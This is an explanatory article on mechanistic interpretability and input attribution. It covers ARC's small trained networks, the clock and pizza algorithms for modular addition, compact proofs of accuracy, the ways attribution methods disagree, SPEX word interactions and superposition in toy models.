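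Neuron 7 computes how far the latest number falls short of the maximum so far. Neuron 6 does nearly the same, but it leaves out the number just before the latest, because it uses only the old value of N2, which doesn't yet include that number. Here is what happens if the first four numbers are 3, 1, 5 and 2.

| Number read | N2 | N4 | N2 + N4 | N7 | N6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
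| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, neuron 7 is 3 because 2 is 3 less than the maximum of 5. Neuron 6 is 1 because, with the 5 left out, the maximum would be 3, which is 1 more than 2. The two neurons differ only when the number left out was the largest, and in that case the second largest can be calculated from neuron 6, here as 2 + 1 = 3. Neuron 1 combines the other four neurons to leave out the number that is one place further back.

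This suggests a complete method, which is to compute the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn and see which omissions change it. ARC hand-built a network that does this and is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network must work at least partly differently.

The account covers only five of the sixteen neurons. Those five have few important connections, while most of the other eleven have many strong ones. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its hand-built network. It also rounded the weights, and nobody has added up the rounding errors, which grow as one neuron's output feeds into the next. As a result, nobody has calculated the network's 95.3% accuracy from its weights. The five neurons explain part of how the network could find the second-largest number, but not why it succeeds as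 often as it does or why it fails on roughly one input in 21.

### Attempts to finish the job

ARC published these networks in January 2026 and challenged others to estimate the accuracy of the 432-weight one as efficiently as sampling does. Some readers took up the challenge in the comments on ARC's LessWrong post. One found that a simple formula accounts for about 99% of the variation in the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second largest so far, and how long ago the largest one appeared. The reader had only a partial idea of how the weights produce this pattern and hadn't examined the other neurons.

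According to another comment, the network gets every answer right if all the inputs except the largest two are set to zero. So the other eight numbers, which should be irrelevant, somehow cause the mistakes. Ablating almost any neuron hurts accuracy badly, so the eleven unexplained neurons probably contribute to the network's answers.

Martin Keane studied how the network turns its final state into a position. The activations follow a spiral as the network reads more numbers, and the output weights convert the angle on that spiral into a position. A smaller correction distinguishes whether the largest number comes before or after the second largest. Keane then used the fact that a ReLU network is linear once we know which neurons are on. For each pair of positions, the remaining steps reduce to a single matrix that we can study with ordinary linear methods.

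These findings are real, but they mostly describe patterns in the activations. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, asked Keane to estimate the accuracy using correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed in runs. In a later comment, apparently from mid-2026, Hilton called the progress on these networks "fairly marginal" and said the challenge was not much closer to being solved.

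ARC's own recent work has mostly turned to untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a network with random weights without running it on any input. They start with the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. For example, if the sum going into a ReLU neuron follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average activation is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The method also tracks how the activations vary together and, at higher settings, how far their distribution differs from a normal one.

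For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate setting did worse than sampling. The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, it estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than that many samples could detect, with an error under 30%.

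Averages work well for random networks because those networks have no learned structure to discover. In a trained network, the weights depend on one another in ways that matter, as in the ten-weight case, where the coefficients are nearly equal. ARC hopes to start with an estimate for a random network and adapt it after each step of training, but says that good estimates for trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models".

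In 2026 ARC opened a contest to improve its estimates for random networks, and encouraged entrants to use language models freely. Hilton reported that many entries in the warm-up round seemed to come from people using them. The first main phase used networks with 32 hidden layers. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey from August 2026, found that improved forms of sampling performed best among the published methods at that depth. The gain from one of ARC's own methods fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. The top entrants on the leaderboard did far better than any of these methods, but they hadn't published how. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced a second phase with wider, shallower networks and a deadline of 17 October 2026.

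### Addition on a clock

The best-known explanation of a trained network's algorithm is for a much larger network and a different task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113, as a clock does with 12. They found that the network turns the numbers into angles.

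A clock makes the method easy to follow. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network doesn't hold the angles themselves but their cosines and sines:

- For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1.
- For 5, the cosine is about −0.87 and the sine is 0.5.

Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the total angle:

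cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

An angle with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.87 is 60°, which is two o'clock. Going round the circle subtracts the 12 automatically.

To pick an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score proportional to the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. The cosine is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other candidate. But the nearest wrong answers score almost as well, with a cosine of 0.87 on the clock and about 0.998 with 113 numbers. The network solves this by using several waves of different frequencies at once. Suppose a second wave goes round the clock five times as fast, so that each hour is 150°.

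| Candidate answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Second wave | −0.87 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The waves all peak at 2 and partly cancel elsewhere, so its lead over the next-highest answer grows from 0.13 to 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail uses five frequencies. A formula made of waves at these frequencies accounts for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

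This has most of what a complete explanation needs. The units are waves, the operations are the two identities, and the derivation covers all 12,769 pairs of numbers at once. It doesn't explain the remaining variation in the scores or why the network uses those five frequencies. Networks that start from different random weights end up with different ones. The explanation is also incomplete at the step where cosines and sines are multiplied together, which the identities require. Nanda and colleagues found these products in the neurons' activations but did not fully derive how a layer of ReLU neurons produces them.

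### Another way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can add modulo 113 and have circles inside it without using those identities. They call the method above the Clock. Some transformers with a slightly different design, in which attention gives every position the same weight, learn a method they call the Pizza.

The Pizza begins by adding the two arrows on the clock face, tip to tail, instead of adding their angles. The arrows for 9 and 5 point to 270° and 150°, and their sum points halfway between, to 210°. The neurons then double this angle to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or two o'clock again.

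This method has a weakness that the Clock lacks. If the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, as 9 and 3 are, their arrows cancel and leave no direction to double. If they are almost opposite, the direction is right but the signal is weak. Using several frequencies helps here too, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

Researchers can also use this weakness to tell the methods apart. In the Clock, a candidate's score depends only on a + b − c, while in the Pizza it also depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues could shift networks from one method to the other by varying their width and the strength of attention, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of a method side by side. So an explanation of one trained network doesn't automatically apply to another that does the same job, even with nearly the same design,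 and someone has to check the weights again.

### From an account to a proof

One demanding way to check an explanation is to turn it into a mathematical proof about the network's accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers, wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving lower bounds on accuracy, and tested these strategies on 151 trained networks.

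There are two easy proofs. The brute-force proof runs every input and gives the exact accuracy, which takes nearly 17 million runs for four numbers from 0 to 63. The trivial proof uses only the fact that accuracy can't be below 0%, which takes no work. Other proofs fall between these two and use knowledge of how the network operates. The network attends most to the largest number and copies that number to the output, so a proof based on this doesn't need to run every combination. It can show, for instance, that even the smaller numbers that draw the most attention away from the largest can't draw enough to change the answer.

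Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs require more understanding of the network, and that a more faithful understanding gives better lower bounds on its accuracy. This supports the idea that a good explanation saves work. But as the proofs got shorter, even the best bounds fell further below the true accuracy.

ARC, which supported this work, blames the strictness of proof. Trained weights never follow a neat description exactly, and a proof has to cover the case where all the small deviations push in the worst direction together. In practice they mostly cancel. ARC therefore prefers what it calls heuristic explanations, which rest on the assumption that there is no further structure unless someone points it out. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, for example, but it's a sensible estimate. ARC's estimate for the same kind of transformer came much closer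 to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. Unlike a correct proof, such an estimate has to change if someone later finds structure that it left out.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the stricter approach to the unexplained middle part of the addition network. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, they asked how the ReLU neurons in a Pizza network double an angle, and whether anyone could prove it without running the layer on every pair of numbers. They concluded that the neurons carry out numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of thin rectangles.

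Let θ be the halfway direction, 210° in the example. Each neuron has its own preferred direction φ, and its activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(θ − φ)), so it is on only when θ is within 90° of φ. The output weights multiply this by cos(2φ − c), where c now stands for the candidate's angle. If there were a neuron for every possible direction, the total would be an integral with an exact value:

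∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) cos(2φ − c) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ − c)

The angle on the right has doubled, and the score is highest when c equals 2θ. A real layer has a limited number of neurons, and each supplies one rectangle. With twelve neurons spaced evenly around the circle, the rectangles for 9 + 5 and the candidate 2 have a total area of about 0.715, while the exact area is 0.667. Despite this 7% error, two o'clock still has the highest score.

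Standard mathematics limits how far a sum of rectangles can be from the true area, so Yip and colleagues could bound the layer's error in time proportional to the number of weights, without trying all the pairs. The formula also explains why the layer needs many neurons that seem to do the same thing in slightly different directions, since each neuron is one rectangle in the sum. The neurons in a trained network are not perfectly evenly spaced, and their weights don't match the formula exactly. The proof bounds the effect of these irregularities but doesn't explain where they come from.

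## Which parts of the input is a decision due to?

Even without a complete explanation of a network, people can ask which parts of an input led to a particular answer. A loan applicant may want to know how much their income counted, and a doctor may want to know which part of a scan did. An input attribution answers with one number for each input variable. (Most papers call this "feature attribution", because they use "feature" to mean an input variable.)

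### Remove, differentiate or fit

Dividing up responsibility for an output is a general problem. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as finding a function that gives a score to each thing that may have shaped the output. Those things can be input variables, parts of the network or training examples. Separate groups of researchers study the three cases, but they mostly use the same three techniques:

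- Remove something and see how the output changes. This can mean covering part of an image with a grey square, ablating a neuron, or retraining the network without one example.
- Take a gradient, which estimates the effect of a small change without making it.
- Make many different combinations of removals, fit a linear model to the resulting outputs, and use its coefficients as the scores.

When applied to input variables, the first and third techniques need only the network's inputs and outputs, so people can use them even if the network is a black box to them. Computing gradients requires the weights, but one calculation covers all the input variables, while removing variables one at a time takes a separate run for each.

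### Four methods on one neuron

The ten-weight network is a good place to compare methods because we know everything about it. When p = 3 and q = 1, its score for "the second is smaller" is p − q = 2. This formula is linear, and with a baseline of zero, all the methods below attribute 3 to p and −1 to q. They give different attributions for the final value of neuron B, which is also 2 but comes from a nonlinear formula, ReLU(p − q).

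Below, f is the value to explain, xᵢ is the actual value of one input variable, and xᵢ′ is its baseline value. The baseline is p = 0 and q = 0, where B is 0.

Gradient times input multiplies each variable by the rate at which the output changes with it:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

At this input, B rises by 1 for each unit of p and falls by 1 for each unit of q. So p gets 3 × 1 = 3 and q gets 1 × (−1) = −1.

Occlusion sets one variable to its baseline and measures how far the output falls:

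f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by xᵢ′)

Setting p to 0 lowers B from 2 to ReLU(−1) = 0, so p gets a score of 2. Setting q to 0 raises B from 2 to 3, so q gets −1. The score for p is lower than before because B reaches 0 when p falls to 1, and lowering p further has no effect.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance each variable has moved:

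(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), p is always larger than q, so the gradients never change. The scores are again 3 and −1.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they share out a payoff among players. We start at the baseline, switch the variables to their actual values one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes. Then we average over every possible order:

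φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of variables, and the sum runs over every set S of variables that doesn't include i. v(S) is the output when the variables in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i.

If p goes first, B rises from 0 to 3, and q then lowers it to 2, so p's credit is 3 and q's is −1. If q goes first, B stays at 0, and p then raises it to 2, so p's credit is 2 and q's is 0. The average credit is 2.5 for p and −0.5 for q.

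The methods disagree because the two variables interact. Switching on p alone adds 3 and switching on q alone adds nothing, but switching on both adds only 2, so the interaction contributes −1. Integrated gradients assigns all of the −1 to q, and Shapley values split it evenly between p and q. Occlusion assigns the full −1 to each variable, which is why its scores add up to 1 instead of 2. We know every weight, every activation and why the network works, but these facts don't determine how to divide the −1.

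### LIME and relevance propagation

LIME is the best-known method that fits a linear model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced it to explain any classifier by approximating the classifier near one input with an interpretable model. LIME switches parts of the input on and off, runs the classifier on each variant, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the original input. It also penalises complicated fits.

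Neuron B has only four such cases. Its value is 2 with both variables on, 3 with only p on, and 0 with only q or neither on. Suppose the weights are 4 for the actual input, 2 for each case with one variable off, and 1 for the case with both off. Without a complexity penalty, the best fit gives p about 2.33 and q about −0.67. Equal weights would give the Shapley values, 2.5 and −0.5. The more strongly the weights favour cases near the actual input, the closer the scores get to 2 and −1, which are the occlusion scores. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) found a weighting with which the fit gives Shapley values for any number of variables, and they called Shapley values used this way SHAP.

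Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, works backwards from the output. It divides the output score among the neurons that fed into it, then divides each neuron's share among its inputs, and so on back to the network's input. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that the total stays the same at every layer.

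The simplest rule divides a neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to the neuron's sum. B's final value came from the old A (3), the old B (0) and q (−1), so the old A gets 3 and passes it back to p, while q gets −1. These scores equal gradient times input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this match as a general result for one standard version of the method on ReLU networks without biases.

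### Compared with what?

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, such as a black image for an object recogniser. The scores then add up to roughly the whole output. But many baselines may meet this condition. Neuron B is 0 whenever the two numbers are equal, so (0, 0), (1, 1) and (5, 5) all qualify. The table gives the scores for p and q in that order. For baselines other than zero, its first row shows the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline.

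| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) | Baseline (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3, −1 | 2, 0 | −2, 4 |
| Occlusion | 2, −1 | 2, 0 | −2, 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, −1 | 2, 0 | −2, 4 |
| Shapley values | 2.5, −0.5 | 2, 0 | −1, 3 |

With the baseline (1, 1), all the methods agree, but only because q has its baseline value and so gets no credit. In the same way, a black pixel gets no credit when the baseline is a black image, even if the network recognises a black cat by it. With (5, 5), the score for p is negative, because 3 is less than 5 and lowering p lowers B. The columns differ because each compares B with a different baseline, so none of them is a mistake.

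Researchers often average over many values from real data instead of choosing one baseline. They must then decide whether the replacement values should be consistent with the inputs that are kept. Suppose a network takes inputs p and q and outputs p, and q equals p throughout the data. If we draw p without regard to q, then q gets no credit, which is right in the sense that the network doesn't use it, but we end up running the network on pairs that never occur. If we draw only values of p that go with the known q, the pairs are realistic, but q gets half the credit because p can be inferred from it. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way but often approximate it in the first way, assuming that the variables are independent to make the calculation practical.

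Sarpong and Commey conclude that there is no "assumption-free" method, and propose a checklist of choices that researchers should report along with their scores.

### Can axioms settle it?

One way to choose among methods is to write down properties that any fair division should have. Several are common to integrated gradients and Shapley values:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline.
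- Dummy: a variable that never affects the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if a function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: two variables with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores.

Occlusion fails completeness on neuron B because its scores, 2 and −1, don't add up to B's output of 2. Linearity is easy to check on the ten-weight network, whose score for "the second is smaller" is B − A. The Shapley values are 2.5 and −0.5 for B, and −0.5 and 0.5 for A. Subtracting A's values from B's gives 3 and −1, which are the Shapley values for p − q.

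Sundararajan and colleagues argue that, of the methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, only integrated gradients has symmetry. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only scores with completeness and two further properties. The more important of the two is consistency, which means that a variable's score must not fall if the model changes so that switching on the variable adds at least as much as before, whichever other variables are on.

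These results are compatible. Shapley values average over many paths, so they fall outside the first group. Integrated gradients lacks consistency, because two functions can match in every on-off combination of the inputs and still have different gradients on the line from all off to all on. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the two methods disagree. When the inputs to min(x, y) go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x, while Shapley values give half to each input. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

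They also require implementation invariance, which means that networks with identical outputs must get identical scores. This is appealing because rescaling the ten-weight network's neurons shouldn't change how much p mattered. But *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that the axiom makes attributions ignore every aspect of the implementation, so they can't distinguish between two mechanisms with the same outputs.

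### Disagreement on real models

The differences are large in practice too. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared mainly about which variables ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

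Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input, the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They used two tables of personal data (one on criminal defendants and one on loan applicants), a collection of news articles, and a collection of photographs.

For a neural network trained on the defendants, with only seven input variables, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in partly opposite orders for multiple people. For the news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their 11 highest-scored words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP, which scored large patches, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

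Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because the methods measure different things. On the tables, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. The first group measures how sensitive the output is to each variable, and the second measures how much each variable contributed compared with a baseline. On neuron B, the plain gradient is 1 for p and −1 for q, so p and q are equally important by that measure, but gradient times input ranks p well above q. Methods can therefore disagree this much without any of their explanations being false, though Krishna and colleagues may be right to suggest that complex models can lead methods to produce different false explanations.

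People don't know what to do when explanations conflict, which is more worrying than the conflict itself. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of the responses participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or effectively didn't know how to choose.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

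People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. A rejected applicant might take a positive score for income as a sign that earning more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this kind of inference can fail completely for any method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. (Their version of linearity requires only that, if the output is a sum of separate functions of each variable, each variable gets the score it would get alone.)

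They imagine a user who must decide between two claims about how a model behaves near an input, for example that raising income raises the score or that it lowers it. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user switches to the second when that one is true. Both are for the worst case among the models the user might be facing. Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each. The theorem states that a user who relies only on the attribution can't beat this trade-off:

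specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

It applies whenever the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, as ordinary ReLU networks do, and the baseline lies outside the region the user is asking about.

Suppose two models each take a single input variable, x, whose baseline is 0 and actual value is 1. The first model's output is x. The second's rises from 0 to 1.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 when x is 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness requires x to have a score of 1 in both models. But raising x slightly above 1 raises the first output and lowers the second, so the score doesn't determine how the output responds to a small change in x.

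Neuron B has the same problem. With the baseline (1, 1), every method in the table gives q a score of 0, yet raising q from 1 to 1.5 cuts B from 2 to 1.5. In general, a score of zero doesn't show that an input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

To find out whether trained networks usually avoid the theorem's worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but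 on images all the methods were about as good as guessing.

### Choosing a method for a question

The theorem rules out using one kind of score to answer a question it wasn't designed for, but attributions can still be useful. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues' main objection to plain gradients uses the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, which they count as a failure because x is responsible for the rise. They are right if the question is how the output got from 0 to 1. But if we want to know whether a small change to x would matter now, zero is the correct answer and integrated gradients' score of 1 is misleading.

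Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always gives the correct answer to that second question if the change is small enough. For larger changes, they recommend running the model on the changed inputs. In one of their examples, a user tests whether a model is sensitive to a 10-pixel watermark on an X-ray. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of variables that may change together, so this approach works best for narrow questions, such as whether another 200 euros of income would change a lender's decision.

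### Which output, and which words?

The question is harder to define for language models, because they produce an answer one token at a time and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help the model predict that an adjective comes next, but the adjective is "noir" because of the word "black". Either could deserve more credit, depending on whether someone wants to know why the model produced an adjective or why it produced "noir" in particular.

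Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, with 120 factual questions. Integrated gradients gave 29% of the total attribution to words the model had already written and 25% to the question. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Concluding from this that the question hardly mattered would be what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. When Nguyen held the model's own words fixed and divided the attribution among the prompt tokens only, nearly half of the top five prompt tokens changed. Even explaining a token's probability instead of its logit changed the ranking considerably.

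Integrated gradients also has a problem with mixture-of-experts models, which may switch from one expert to another as the input moves from the baseline to the real prompt. A switch makes the output jump, and gradients don't capture jumps, so the scores no longer add up to the change in output. With 200 steps along the path, their sum was typically off by 47% of the true change. This error fell to 17% when Nguyen kept the choice of experts fixed.

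Nguyen observes that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover integrated gradients on such a model, because the method isn't complete there. This doesn't guarantee that the method is reliable, but its rankings did contain information. For 91% of the answer tokens, masking tokens in order of their scores worsened the prediction faster than masking them in random order.

### Removing words from a prompt

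Words have no neutral replacement comparable to grey for a pixel. Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and the output may then change because of the bad grammar instead of the missing meaning. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces the word with a mask token, so removing "green" from "He is a green hand" still leaves a token in its place. The paper describes this as a clean baseline, but that seems doubtful for models whose training data rarely included such tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probability of the response given the actual token with the response's probability when that position could hold any token in the vocabulary, so it doesn't need to choose a replacement.

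Removing words from a prompt can also understate how much they matter. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) removes one component of a prompt at a time and counts how often the model's answer changes. One prompt asks how many hours two people will take to finish a 360-piece puzzle, given their speeds, and the model answers 1 five times out of five. Without the puzzle size and the speeds, it still answers 1 four times out of five. The model can't calculate the answer without those numbers, but it could guess it, or might have seen the puzzle before. So if the answer rarely changes when the numbers are removed, that doesn't show that the model ignored them when it had them.

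Removing tokens one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each token, and current models accept prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tests attributions by removing tokens in at most 20 groups. Methods that work backwards through the network need much less computation. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations, regardless of the number of input variables. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation adapted to attention, to find which parts of long prompts matter when language models design algorithms.

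### Words that work together

A score for each word can't represent what words do in combination. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" are each negative, but together they are positive. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods with one score per word gave both words positive scores. The positive effect belongs to the pair, like the −1 that belongs to p and q jointly in neuron B. If we list that −1 separately, with 3 for p, 0 for q and −1 for the pair, we don't have to divide it between p and q, so there is no disagreement about how to do so.

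There are too many combinations of words to test one by one. A text of 100 words contains about 75 million sets of five words. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few combinations usually matter. It writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each set of words. The sign of each term depends on whether an odd or even number of the words in its set are present. Most of these terms are close to zero. To find the large ones, SPEX chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, the kind used to reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. It then uses the changes in output to identify which words belong to each large term.

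SPEX works for inputs of about 1,000 words. Kang and colleagues masked random parts of the text and tested how well each method's scores predicted the model's output. SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score words separately.

Kang and colleagues also tried SPEX on a trick question. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, read about a runaway trolley heading away from five people tied to the track, and was asked whether it was true that "You should not pull the lever". It wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two uses of the word "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". They take this as a sign that the model was responding to the famous version of the problem, in which the trolley is heading towards the people. That reading is plausible and more informative than the single-word scores, but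 the interaction doesn't show what the model did with those words.

SPEX needs around 20,000 runs for a text of 100 words. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this about tenfold. They noticed that when a large set of words matters, smaller sets within it usually matter too. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains small trees to imitate the model's responses to masked text and extracts the interactions from them. These are the trees' interactions, which may differ from the model's. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, estimate that difference and correct for it where they have enough runs to do so reliably. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets.

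These tests measure how well the scores predict a model's response to text with words removed at random. When the masks are chosen uniformly, about half the words are missing, so good results don't guarantee that the same combinations matter in the sentences people actually write. The output is also hard to read. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) says that complex combinations of words are difficult even for researchers to interpret. It also questions one of the main checks on SPEX, which compares its results with human annotations on a question-answering task. The annotators marked which sentences contained the answer, but not how those sentences worked together, so a match with their annotations doesn't confirm the interactions SPEX reports.

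## In what units should the steps be described?

Scores for words and their combinations leave out everything that happens between input and output. Neurons are the obvious units for describing those steps, since a network is already divided into them, but they aren't always the best. In the ten-weight network, the subtraction became clear only when we used the difference A − B, a direction across two neurons, as the unit.

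*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that a single neuron plays a different role from a mixture of several, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. The individual numbers in a transformer's residual stream have no such special role. If we rotated the stream's coordinates and adjusted the weights that write to it and read from it to match, the outputs would stay the same, but every number in the stream would mean something different. So it makes sense to ask what a neuron stands for, but not what the 500th number in the residual stream does.

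### Neurons with several jobs

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If that neuron is on, we can't tell from it alone whether the photograph shows a cat or a car. But if a second neuron responds to cat faces and bicycles, and both are on, we can tell from the combination that the photograph probably shows a cat.

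According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do this systematically because they represent more features than they have neurons. Each feature gets its own direction across many neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. In 1,000 dimensions, for example, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically only about 0.03 from zero. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, features interfere with one another, so when one is on, others look slightly on as well.

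### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built very small networks to see whether training would produce superposition. The inputs were artificial lists of numbers, each standing for one feature. A feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list x into a shorter list h and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

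x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) measures how far h points along each direction. The loss is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)² over all features, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

With five features and only two numbers in h, the network represented more features when they were zero more often. When they were never zero, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

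In an opposite pair, one feature makes a number positive and the other makes it negative, and ReLU then separates them. (The ten-weight network does the reverse, using two neurons for one number.) In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine of about 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart, with a cosine of about −0.81. The table shows what happens when each direction has a length of 1.203, every bias is −0.447, and some features have the value 1 while the rest are zero.

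| Features that are on | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single feature at full strength comes out exactly right, because the bias cancels the interference with its neighbours. Two neighbouring features that are on together come out too strong. When features 1 and 3 are on together, both disappear and feature 2, which was off, comes out at 0.45. Two or more features are on together in about 8% of cases if each is on a tenth of the time, and in 81% if each is on half the time. The arrangement may therefore be worth its errors when features are rarely on.

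Superposition in this network depends on the ReLU, because a version without it kept only the most important features, however rare they were. Elhage and colleagues also showed that small networks can calculate absolute values with features in superposition, so networks can compute with such features as well as store them. They suggested that a real network may be a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

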